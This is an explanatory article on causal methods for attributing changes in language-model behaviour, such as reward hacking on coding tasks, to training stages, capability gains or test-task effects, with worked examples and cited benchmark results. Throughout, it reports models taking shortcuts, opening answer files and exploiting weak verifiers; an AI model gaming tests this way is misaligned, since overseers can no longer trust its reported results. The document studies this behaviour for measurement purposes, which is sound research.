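# Attributing changes in AI model behaviour to training stages or to task-level causes

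## What changes, how it is measured, and what could cause it

Developers train a large language model in several stages, and its behaviour can change at each one. For example, it may refuse more requests, write longer answers, or cheat more often on tests. Attribution means working out what caused such a change. Possible causes include the training itself, a gain or loss of ability that resulted from it, and the tasks used to measure the behaviour.

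In a hypothetical case, a developer saves a copy of a model, trains the model with reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and the updates make well-scored attempts more likely), and saves a second copy. The developer then gives each copy 100 coding tasks that a model can pass by cheating, for example by opening a file that contains the answers. The earlier copy cheats on 20 tasks and the later copy on 12. Reinforcement learning may have made the model less disposed to cheat. It may instead have only made the model a better programmer, so that its honest attempts succeed more often and it has less to gain from cheating. Or the developer may have changed the task set between the two tests, and the new tasks were easier.

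The numbers fit all three explanations, but each predicts a different result. If the model's disposition changed, the change should persist on harder tasks. If only its ability grew, the shortcuts should return once the tasks are too hard for the improved model. If the tasks account for the whole drop, the earlier copy would also score about 12 on the new set.

Real comparisons have often shown the opposite, with more shortcuts (known as reward hacking) after reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) ran 13 models as agents on multi-step jobs such as searching logs and building data pipelines. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from the same base model by reinforcement learning. The same explanations are possible here. R1-Zero also succeeded at somewhat more of the tasks, 81.2% against 77.8%,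 and all 13 models took more shortcuts when Thaman made the honest work harder but left the shortcuts unchanged.

### Stages and checkpoints

Training recipes differ between developers, but Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published its data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages that produce a base model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. A long-context extension then trains the model to handle long documents, using 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on the model's size.

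Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training moves the model towards the better answer in each of many pairs. Olmo 3 does this with direct preference optimization (DPO). The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores the model's answers, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution.

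A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at one point in training. Anyone can download whole series of checkpoints. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the base model, the versions after SFT, after DPO and after a first round of RLVR, and the finished assistant. Researchers who rerun the training can save far more checkpoints. The rerun of OLMo 2's later stages in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) has one for every 1,000 updates of midtraining and SFT, every 500 updates of DPO and every 200 steps of RLVR.

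A checkpoint's label only roughly indicates what went into it. Olmo 3's midtraining data already include instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, so a skill that shows up after SFT may have started earlier. For the larger model, the developers merged two parallel midtraining runs. They also ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, so the released "model after SFT" is one result chosen from several.

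### Two outcomes, one of them missing

To say that a stage caused a change is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians write this down with potential outcomes, a notation that Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, trace to work on randomized experiments in the 1920s. Let T be 1 if the developer runs the stage and 0 if not, and let Y be the behaviour of interest, here the share of tasks on which the model takes a shortcut. Y(1) is the share that the finished model would show with the stage, and Y(0) the share without it. The causal effect of the stage is

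Y(1) − Y(0).

With 12% and 20% in those places, the effect is −8 percentage points.

A finished model either went through a training stage or did not, so its behaviour can be measured in only one of those two cases, and the value for the other has to come from elsewhere. Cinelli and colleagues repeat Paul Holland's name for this, "the fundamental problem of causal inference". Drug trials get around it by randomizing many patients and comparing group averages. A developer often has only one model, which was expensive to train. Training the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including about 47 days for the base model.

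The checkpoint from before a training stage can stand in for the model trained without that stage only if the stage is the last one and "without the stage" means stopping there. For an earlier stage, the comparison model must also go through the later stages. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a stage's effect on the final model by comparison with a run in which the weights stay fixed during that stage's steps and all later steps proceed from there. For a finished Olmo model, the counterpart without SFT is therefore a model that went from the base straight into DPO and RLVR. Somebody has to train that model or, as Zhang and colleagues do, estimate how it would behave.

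Researchers can observe both outcomes on a small scale. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, in groups whose members were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, depending on the run, they replaced one row of one training batch with a 194-token passage about a real person, a matched passage about an invented person, or random characters, or they kept the original text. Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two fluent passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other, by 0.039 nats for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one (a nat is a unit of prediction error). The direction was the same for all eight random seeds.

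At the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either difference. For the invented person, this is decent evidence of forgetting, since their test could have detected an effect of 0.025 nats. For the real person, the smallest detectable effect was 0.079 nats, larger than the original gain, so the test would probably have missed the effect even if none of it had faded. Still, a researcher with only the last checkpoint would have concluded that the passage had no effect, despite the effect measured at the early checkpoint.

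### A graph of the causes

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Five variables are enough here. T is now any training intervention, such as running or skipping a stage, adding a dataset or changing a reward. C is capability, how well the model can do a kind of task when it tries. B is the base model from which training starts. X stands for features of the test tasks, such as their difficulty, answer format and mix. Y is the measured behaviour.

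Arrows run from T to Y, from T to C, and from C to Y. Training can therefore change the behaviour directly, as when a penalty for opening answer files teaches the model not to open them, or through capability, as when better programming leaves fewer tasks on which the file is useful. C is a mediator, a variable that the intervention changes and that in turn changes the behaviour. The total effect of T is the difference it makes to Y through both routes.

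B has arrows to C and to Y, since base models differ in what they know and in the habits they learned from their data. This does not bias an experiment that starts every run from the same base model. Among released models, B usually has an arrow to T as well, because developers decide how to train a model partly based on what it can already do. B is then a confounder, because it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and it can make two groups of models differ in Y even where the training had no effect.

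The task (X) has an arrow to behaviour (Y) and another to measured capability, since accuracy depends on the questions. No arrow runs from training (T) to X, because training a model does not change the test. When the two checkpoints face different tasks, part of the difference in Y comes from the tasks, and that part can be large. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and for the same set of agents the rate of reward hacking ranged from 16.3% in one family of tasks to 82.5% in another.

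Models usually hack more on harder tasks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid solutions and exploitable bugs in three puzzle games, set each game to five levels of difficulty, and found more hacking at the harder levels for most of their five models. On a logic benchmark with 20 levels, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, counted 40 shortcuts in the easier ten levels and 458 in the harder ten. But in *Countdown-Code* (2026), hacking rates were lower on the harder of two programming benchmarks, perhaps because taking a shortcut also requires skill. Those two benchmarks differ in more than difficulty, so the evidence is not clear-cut, but it is enough to rule out using a rule of thumb to correct a comparison for difficulty.

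An arrow in a causal diagram doesn't show how large an effect is or whether it is the same everywhere. In Thaman's data, the gap in shortcut-taking between the two DeepSeek models is 13.3 percentage points on the standard tasks and 18.4 on the hard ones. Any estimate of how training changed shortcut-taking therefore depends on the tasks used to measure it.

### What "stage" refers to

Researchers use the word "stage" for three different things, and only one of them is T.

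In some comparisons, the treatment is a training stage that the developer either ran or skipped. Olmo 3 has a variant, RL-Zero, that goes directly from the base model to RLVR, while the main line goes through SFT and DPO first. Comparing the two comes close to measuring what SFT and DPO contribute, but does not isolate their effect, because the RL-Zero models also have their own reinforcement-learning data.

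In other studies, the treatment is something other than the training stage, and the stage is just when it was applied. For example, a developer might mix the same harmful documents into pretraining or into fine-tuning and compare the damage. Speck and Shepard describe earlier work by Kwok and colleagues, who disturbed a model's weights at a chosen step and found the response strongest early in training. This result shows when a disturbance has the most effect, but it cannot establish what early training contributed.

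Sometimes "stage" means only how far training has progressed, as when someone compares a model after 200 steps of RLVR with the same model after 2,000. The later checkpoint has had more training, but it has also seen different data, often at a different learning rate. If shortcuts become steadily less frequent across such checkpoints, the trend describes progress within RLVR. It is evidence about the effect of using RLVR at all only if the first checkpoint is a fair substitute for a model trained without it.

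### When capability is a mediator and when it is a confounder

The usual tool for comparing models that differ in several ways is regression, which fits an equation that predicts Y from several variables at once. The coefficient on T then gives the difference in Y between treated and untreated models that have the same values of the other variables. Suppose that models with reinforcement learning take shortcuts 8 points less often than models without it, and that the gap shrinks to 3 points once the equation includes benchmark accuracy.

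If the researcher trained the same base model both ways, the training caused the difference in accuracy. The 8 points are then the total effect, and the 3 points are at best the part that does not pass through capability. If the researcher wanted the total effect, adding accuracy to the equation was a mistake, because accuracy is a mediator. *Regression and Causality* (2020) gives the general rule that an equation for the total effect should leave mediators out. Economists call variables that should be left out "bad controls", and *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) discusses the problem. In an experiment of this type, Helff and colleagues trained two identical base models with the same RLVR pipeline and changed only the automatic check. The model with the weaker check learned to exploit it. If the two models' abilities had also differed by more than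 chance produces between runs, the check would have been the cause.

Now suppose that various companies released the models and chose their stronger ones for reinforcement learning. Accuracy then differed before the training began, so the 8-point difference mixes the effect of training with the effect of initial strength. The 3-point difference, which controls for accuracy, is the better estimate of the total effect, assuming that accuracy captures what matters about being strong. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, covers both cases by advising readers to control for confounders and not for mediators.

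Data alone cannot show whether a difference in capability is a mediator or a confounder. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000), in *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect*, point out that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and can be separated only on conceptual grounds. Here, the distinction depends on where the difference in capability came from.

When released models are compared, a difference in success rate often comes partly from the training being studied and partly from other causes. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share their architecture and pretraining, so R1-Zero's higher success rate must come from post-training, and it is a mediator when the question is what post-training as a whole did. Its role is less clear when the question is what reinforcement learning did, because the two models also differ in the rest of their post-training. Thaman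 describes the result as an association for that reason. Comparisons within other companies' line-ups are even less controlled. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 79.5% of Thaman's tasks and took shortcuts 0.9% of the time, while its reasoning model o3 succeeded on 87.9% and took shortcuts 11.8% of the time. These figures don't show how much of o3's extra success came from reinforcement learning, so adjusting for success would remove some confounding and some of the real effect, in unknown proportions. Adjusting for capability measured before the training would be safer, because the training cannot have affected it, but outsiders have no such measure for most released models.

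Researchers have responded to these difficulties in four ways, and most combine several. The first adjusts for the test tasks by giving the compared models the same tasks, and the same preparation for them, before attributing any difference to training. The second splits the total effect into a part caused by changes in capability and a part that is not. The third, which is more expensive, reruns the training without the stage, or with a matched substitute, to produce the missing comparison model. The fourth compares the internals of checkpoints to find what changed, then swaps parts between them to test whether those parts produce the behaviour.

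## The view that much apparent change comes from the test tasks

The best support for adjusting for the test tasks comes from experiments in which large differences between models nearly disappeared once researchers equalized the models' preparation or changed the question format. Most of this evidence concerns accuracy on benchmarks, and it applies only partly to behaviour such as cheating.

### Changes in the mix of tasks

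Suppose a developer tests a model for cheating before and after a round of training, but raises the share of hard tasks in the suite from 30% to 60% between the two tests. The model's cheating rate falls from 30% to 24% on hard tasks and from 10% to 8% on easy ones. The overall rate still rises, from 16% (0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10%) to 17.6% (0.6 × 24% + 0.4 × 8%), because hard tasks, on which the model cheats more, now make up a larger share of the suite.

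Demographers have the same trouble when they compare death rates in populations of different ages, and in 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a change in two. Let p be a class's share of the tasks and r the rate of the behaviour within that class, with a prime (′) for the second test. The change in the overall rate is then

Σ (p′ − p) × (r + r′)/2 + Σ (r′ − r) × (p + p′)/2,

where each sum runs over the classes. The first sum is the part due to the task mix: the change in each share, multiplied by the average of the two rates. The second is the part due to rates within classes: the change in each rate, multiplied by the average of the two shares.

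| Task class | Share of suite | Cheating rate | Part from mix | Part from rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% → 60% | 0.30 → 0.24 | +8.1 points | −2.7 points |
| Easy | 70% → 40% | 0.10 → 0.08 | −2.7 points | −1.1 points |
| Whole suite | | 16% → 17.6% | +5.4 points | −3.8 points |

The averaging is a convention. Using the old rates to weight the change in mix and the new shares to weight the change in rates would give +6.0 for the mix and −4.4 for the rates. Using the new rates and the old shares would give +4.8 and −3.2. Both choices lead to the same conclusion in this example, but they may not when the mix and the rates both change a lot.

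The split is arithmetic, and its accuracy depends on how well the classes match between the old and new tasks. If the new "hard" tasks are harder than the old ones, the difference appears in the second sum and looks like a change in the model. A developer who still has both checkpoints can avoid this problem by running them on the same tasks. The split is most useful when the old checkpoint is gone and only its rates by class remain.

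The mix of questions can affect how two models compare even when both take the same test. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes an experiment that drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, including at random and in the proportions of two well-known evaluations. Changing the proportions shifted the models' scores and sometimes reversed which of two models scored higher. This can happen whenever the gap between the models differs from one class of task to another, as it did for Thaman's two DeepSeek models.

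### What a format demands

Two tasks can test the same ability but differ in what else they require. Developmental psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. A child may know what a character in a story believes and still fail a test of that knowledge because the child misunderstood the question or couldn't hold several facts in mind.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same thing in language models. In one comparison, they either had the model write out the answer to a reasoning problem or compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of answers. In the other, they either asked the model a direct question, such as which of two sentences was more grammatical, or measured the probabilities it gave to the words themselves. Models did worse on the more demanding versions, writing the answer and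 responding to the direct question, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

The last finding matters for comparing checkpoints, because a later checkpoint has had more training. Suppose two checkpoints know the same grammar, but only the later one can follow an instruction to reply with "1" or "2". Grammatical knowledge would seem to appear between the two when they are asked directly, even though a comparison of their probabilities would show no change. The extra training taught the model to follow the instruction, so a researcher who reports that the model learned grammar has misidentified the effect of training.

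*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) offers similar evidence, though it separates format from content less cleanly. It compared its own model rankings with those of HELM, an existing collection of evaluation results, on 14 benchmarks. The average rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.74 on ten of them but only 0.25 on the four that required free-text answers to match a label exactly. The correlation was probably lower on those four because HELM's prompts included worked examples, which show a model the expected format, while the new prompts had none. These correlations are rough because only three models appeared in both sets of results.

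*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that both ask models to score software vulnerabilities and to identify attackers. The same ten models ranked quite differently on the two benchmarks, with rank agreement of 0.29 for scoring vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers. The benchmarks use different rules for extracting and scoring answers, but they also use different questions, so the rules may not account for all of the disagreement.

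### Training on the test task

A model may also do well on a format because its developer prepared it for that format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task, which they define as any use of knowledge about the evaluation during training. It differs from contamination, where the test questions themselves leak into the training data. Some developers add instructions and answers to the pretraining data, and others choose their pretraining mixture based on benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an especially direct method, which scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps only the top 10% of the text. These practices don't break any rules, but they mean that a benchmark score partly measures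 how well the developer prepared the model for the test.

To find out how large that part is, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because around then technical reports began to mention practices of this kind. They tested all of them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about world knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They then fitted the equation

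A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r.

A is accuracy. C is pretraining compute (not capability, as in the graph above), estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The accuracy of random guessing is r, about 0.25 on a test with four options. The threshold c_e is the level of log compute at which models start to do better than guessing. Below it, the max term is zero and more compute does not improve accuracy. Above it, α is the gain in accuracy per unit of log compute. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones with the same compute.

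Newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU (estimated θ = 0.073) and about 19 points higher on GSM8K (estimated θ = 0.191). Developers appeared to have learned to get much more out of the same amount of compute.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models gained far more than the newer ones, and many rose from chance accuracy to well above it. When the researchers fitted the equation again, the absolute value of θ had fallen to 0.005 on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. On MMLU, the remaining difference slightly favoured the older models.

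If preparation explains the newer models' lead, preparing older models in the same way should produce a similar lead. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the larger older models on the same data and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. After a further round of fine-tuning for both groups, the absolute difference fell to 0.6 points.

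The researchers could also produce the gap by changing the test format. ARC Challenge (school-level questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees the list of options and its answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation. In this format, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, with all the options listed, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. After fine-tuning on the multiple-choice data, neither gap was statistically significant. Conversely, switching MMLU to cloze format reduced the newer models' lead from about 7 points to less than 1. This is evidence against memorized answers as the main explanation, since a model that had memorized MMLU should have kept an advantage in either format.

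A model's preparation for a test can also affect how sudden a change looks. On MMLU, the older models guessed until pretraining compute reached about 10²² operations, then improved sharply. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to improve at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A jump in score between two checkpoints may therefore mean that the model has learned to handle the test format, after its knowledge had grown more slowly without affecting its score.

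### The causal assumptions

In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out what one has to assume to read these results causally. In their graph, a model's date N influences its compute C and its preparation for the test, here called P. Compute may also influence preparation, because a larger dataset is likely to contain more test-like material. All three influence accuracy:

P = f(C) + φN + noise

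A = g(C) + ψN + γP + noise.

The direct effect of being newer is ψ, and the indirect effect, through preparation (P), is γφ. Nobody outside the companies can observe P, since most developers don't publish their data. But the researchers can make P the same for every model by fine-tuning them all on the same data. Any lead that newer models still have at equal compute is then an estimate of ψ, and the part that disappeared is an estimate of γφ.

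On MMLU, the indirect effect was 7.1 points (standard error 1.8) and the direct effect was −0.4 (0.9). On GSM8K, the figures were 16.8 (3.2) and 0.0 (3.2). The standard error on GSM8K is large enough that a direct effect of six points in either direction would still be compatible with the result.

This reading holds only if the fine-tuning is heavy enough that earlier preparation no longer matters. The researchers' evidence for this is that the older models caught up, which is suggestive but rather circular, because they would also have caught up if the fine-tuning had repaired a real weakness.

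This reading also requires that fine-tuning after pretraining has much the same effect as preparation during it. The evidence for this is better. A classifier given only a model's compute and accuracy could tell older models from newer ones 64.6% of the time on MMLU and 73.9% on GSM8K. After the older models were fine-tuned, it was right about 52% of the time on both, which is close to chance. However, two models with the same score for the same compute may still differ in other ways.

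Lastly, the equations assume that effects add up, so that a given amount of preparation helps old and new models equally. If newer models learn more from each example, part of the gain comes from the interaction between date and preparation, and the equations have no term for it.

### Whether equal fine-tuning erases real differences

Training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model a good deal of mathematics. If newer models really did reason better, and older models learned the same reasoning during the adjustment, the gap would close and an analyst would wrongly conclude that it had only ever reflected differences in test preparation.

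The researchers' main reply is that their adjustment removed a gap they had created themselves, where they knew the lead came from preparation. This check is necessary, but a procedure that removed every difference between models would also pass it. Further evidence is needed to show that real differences survive.

After the adjustment, models with more compute still scored higher, and the fitted equation accounted for 99% of the variation in MMLU accuracy. The result also did not depend on fine-tuning settings that happened to suit older models. When the researchers gave only the newer models the best of five learning rates, the MMLU gap moved from −0.5 points to +0.5. The cloze experiment doesn't involve fine-tuning, so the objection does not apply to it. The case for a format effect on MMLU is therefore strong. GSM8K has no equivalent test, and its fine-tuning data teach content as well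 as format, so the objection remains largely unanswered there.

In a larger follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76 (where 1 means the same order), and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For base models, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) before fine-tuning also predicted the results afterwards. This suggests that fine-tuning did not overwrite the differences between models.

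That is a good answer to the claim that the adjustment erases general strength, but a weaker one where one training stage has taught one particular skill. After the adjustment, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across models and benchmarks. Perhaps the other factors were only differences in preparation, as the researchers suggest, but a model's real specialities would also fade if every other model were trained in them.

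Some gaps remained after the adjustment. On five harder benchmarks, newer models initially led by 1.4 to 3.6 points. The adjustment nearly eliminated the lead on two of them, GPQA and MuSR, but the lead remained significant on MMLU Pro (falling from 3.6 points to 2.4) and on the hardest MATH problems (from 1.6 to 1.3). The researchers suspected a mismatch with the fine-tuning data, since MMLU Pro offers ten options and most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the adjusted gap fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Their explanation is plausible, but if analysts can attribute every vanished gap to preparation and every surviving gap to poorly matched data, no result can count against the theory. It would help to decide in advance how much preparation is enough.

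The adjustment also changes what the score means. Zhang and colleagues describe the adjusted score as a model's potential, and recommend direct testing for predicting how a model will perform as it stands. A developer who asks what a training stage did to the product should count preparation as part of the effect, because users benefit from it, but should try to remove it when asking whether the stage improved reasoning.

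MMLU dates from 2020 and GSM8K from 2021. The newest models in the original experiment are from mid-2024, so the gaps of 7 and 19 points describe a past generation of models. The method is still useful, and researchers have since applied it to training stages.

### The same adjustment applied to post-training

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared base models for mathematics with versions that other groups had trained further with SFT or RLVR. In published results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model.

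Wang and Heckel prepared every model in two steps. They first ran reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, which teaches the model the expected format. Then they ran it on the benchmark's questions without the answers. The model attempted each question 32 times, and an attempt earned a reward if its answer matched the most common one. After this, the average gap nearly vanished. Before this preparation, a small Llama model scored 0.6% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, while its RLVR version scored 50.0%. After both were prepared the same way, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%.

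Even after the procedure, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead. When Wang and Heckel prepared the models on half of the problems and tested them on the other half, accuracy was almost the same, so the models had not simply settled on answers to particular questions.

They conclude that many reported gains from SFT and RLVR reflect familiarity with the task rather than a real difference in reasoning. But the preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so the base model is no longer an untreated comparison for measuring what RLVR contributed. The gap would close even if RLVR had a large effect, as long as a few hundred steps were enough to produce it. It is safer to conclude that the base model probably already had most of what it needed and RLVR made it usable, since one labelled example and the model's own majority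 votes were enough to bring it close to the others. Part of the original 27-point gap may also come from differences in testing, because those scores came from separate papers.

The choice of preparation also affects the results. When Wang and Heckel instead fine-tuned one model on different sets of 1,000 worked solutions, its accuracy varied by over 16% depending on the set. An adjustment meant to remove an artefact can evidently create one. When they tried the majority-vote step without the single labelled question on a benchmark of clinical cases, the model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, which was an easy way to make its answers agree.

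### Behaviour other than accuracy

There is less evidence about behaviour such as manipulation or cheating, and most of it concerns how models rank against each other. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites a large human study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which larger models were more persuasive, but mostly lost that advantage once the analysis accounted for basic matters such as staying on topic. It also cites an experiment on manipulation in several environments, where a model's rank in one environment was almost unrelated to its rank in another (the average rank correlation was 0.055).

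*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for twelve models on four safety benchmarks. Agreement among the four rankings of the models was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance. A developer whose new checkpoint does better on one of these benchmarks therefore has little reason to call it safer in general. However, the benchmarks measure different behaviours. One measures compliance with harmful requests, two measure whether planted instructions can hijack an agent, and the last measures misconduct in pursuit of a goal. A model could easily do well on one of these and badly on another, so low agreement does not show that the tasks created the differences.

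Equal fine-tuning is also harder to use here. A developer who wants to compare how often two checkpoints cheat on coding tasks would naturally fine-tune both on solved coding tasks first. If the solutions are honest, this may remove the cheating, and with it the difference the developer wanted to explain. It would be safer to teach only the mechanics of the test, such as opening files and submitting an answer, and to check on separate tasks that the cheating rate has not changed.

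Rewording the test carries no such risk, because it doesn't change the models. The developer can run both checkpoints on the same problems in several formats and at several levels of difficulty. Difficulty also affects other safety measurements, such as how easily a monitor can spot misconduct in a model's written reasoning. If the later checkpoint cheats less in every version, the format is an unlikely explanation. If it cheats less only where the instructions resemble its training data, the developer has probably measured how well training prepared it for those instructions.

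## The view that effects should be split into a direct part and a part through capability

A later checkpoint may cheat less than an earlier one on the same tasks in the same format only because it can solve more of them honestly. Mediation analysis, a branch of causal statistics, is meant to separate this effect from the other effects of the training. With capability as the mediator, the direct effect is the change in behaviour that would have happened if the training had not changed capability. These effects are much harder to estimate than to define, because they involve a model that nobody has, with the habits of the trained model and the abilities of the untrained one.

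### Controlled and natural effects

The notation extends the potential outcomes used earlier. C(1) is the capability that results with the training, and C(0) is the capability without it. Y(t, c) is the behaviour under training choice t if capability had the value c. The trained model shows Y(1, C(1)) and the untrained one shows Y(0, C(0)), so the total effect is

TE = E[Y(1, C(1)) − Y(0, C(0))],

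where E means the average over tasks.

The controlled direct effect compares the two models at one fixed level of capability:

CDE(c) = E[Y(1, c) − Y(0, c)].

The controlled direct effect can differ depending on the level at which capability is held fixed, so a single training change may have many controlled direct effects. It also has no indirect counterpart, as Judea Pearl pointed out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), a paper that first appeared in 2001. Fixing capability blocks the path through it, but no value of capability blocks the direct path while leaving the indirect one open.

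Natural effects instead let capability take the value that it would have had with or without the training. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) credits the idea to James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992 and to Pearl. In Pearl's version, the natural direct and indirect effects are

NDE = E[Y(1, C(0)) − Y(0, C(0))]

NIE = E[Y(0, C(1)) − Y(0, C(0))].

The natural direct effect (NDE) is the effect that training would have if it left capability unchanged. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the effect of giving the untrained model the trained model's capability and changing nothing else. The two add up to the total effect (TE) only if the change in capability affects behaviour equally with and without the training. Otherwise, the remainder, TE − NDE − NIE, is called the interaction.

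### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer gives a model the same 1,000 coding tasks before and after a round of training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks beyond the model's reach | 500 | 200 |
| Shortcuts on those tasks | 200 (40%) | 100 (50%) |
| Tasks within its reach | 500 | 800 |
| Shortcuts on those tasks | 20 (4%) | 48 (6%) |
| Shortcuts overall | 22% | 14.8% |

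After training, the model takes shortcuts at a higher rate both on tasks it cannot do and on tasks it can. If each rate is comparable before and after training, the controlled direct effect is +10 percentage points on the tasks it cannot do and +2 on the rest. Yet the total effect is −7.2 points, which on its own would suggest that the training made the model more honest.

The natural direct effect combines the later model's rates with the earlier model's reach, which gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 6% = 28%, or 6.0 points above the original 22%. The natural indirect effect combines the earlier model's rates with the later model's reach, which gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2%, or 10.8 points below 22%. The two effects sum to −4.8 points, but the total change is −7.2 points, so the interaction is −2.4 points. It is negative because training raised shortcut-taking most on the kind of task that it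 made rarer ((10 − 2) × (−0.3) = −2.4).

Statisticians don't all put the interaction in the same place.

| Treatment of the interaction | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | +6.0 | −10.8 | −2.4 |
| Part of the indirect effect | +6.0 | −13.2 | |
| Part of the direct effect | +3.6 | −10.8 | |

*A First Course in Causal Inference* measures the indirect effect with the training switched on so that the two parts add up to the total. This gives an indirect effect of −13.2. Kitagawa's formula would divide the interaction equally, giving a direct effect of +4.8 and an indirect effect of −12.0. In all the versions here, the direct effect is positive and the indirect effect is negative and larger in size, but the signs can differ between versions when the interaction is big.

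A developer who will deploy the model on tasks like these can rely on the total effect. If users are likely to bring much harder tasks, the +10 points on tasks the model can't do is more useful, because the model will fail at many more of the tasks it is given.

### Effective robustness, an early version of the idea

Researchers in computer vision made a similar adjustment without describing it as mediation. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and photographs from other sources. Classifiers that did better on ImageNet usually did better on the other photographs too. A method that raised accuracy on the other photographs might therefore have improved the classifier in general without making it more robust to the change of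 source.

To separate the two, they took models with standard training and fitted a curve, β, that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on ImageNet. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that curve:

accuracy on new photographs − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

Most of the techniques they tested left models roughly on the curve. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which in several cases lifted a model above the curve.

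The same calculation works for shortcuts. If untrained models all took shortcuts on 40% of the tasks beyond their reach and 4% of the rest, the curve would give a rate of 11.2% for a model with 20% of tasks beyond its reach. The trained model's rate of 14.8% is 3.6 points higher, which equals the direct effect in the last row of the table above. But the curve runs through many models that differ in their data and tendencies as well as their capability. The distance from the curve is a direct effect only if an untrained model would move along the curve as it became more capable.

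### Why randomised training is not enough

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) proved in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* that the data determine the average indirect effect under a condition they call sequential ignorability. Zhou and Wodtke (2025) explain what conditions of this type require in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*. Among tasks or models with the same characteristics before training, no unmeasured variable may influence any two of the training, capability and the behaviour. No variable that the training changes may influence both capability and the behaviour, even if the analyst measures it. Each level of capability must also have some chance of occurring both with and without the training.

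If a developer randomly chooses which copies of a base model to train, nothing about the copies can influence both whether they are trained and how they later behave, apart from chance differences between runs. But the developer has not randomly assigned capability. Whether a model can do a task depends on features of the task that may also affect how likely the model is to take a shortcut.

In the invented example, this could explain the whole direct effect. The following counts produce exactly the rates given above.

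| Tasks | Number | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach both times | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| Brought within reach by the training | 300 | 100 | 28 |
| Beyond reach both times | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 220 | 148 |

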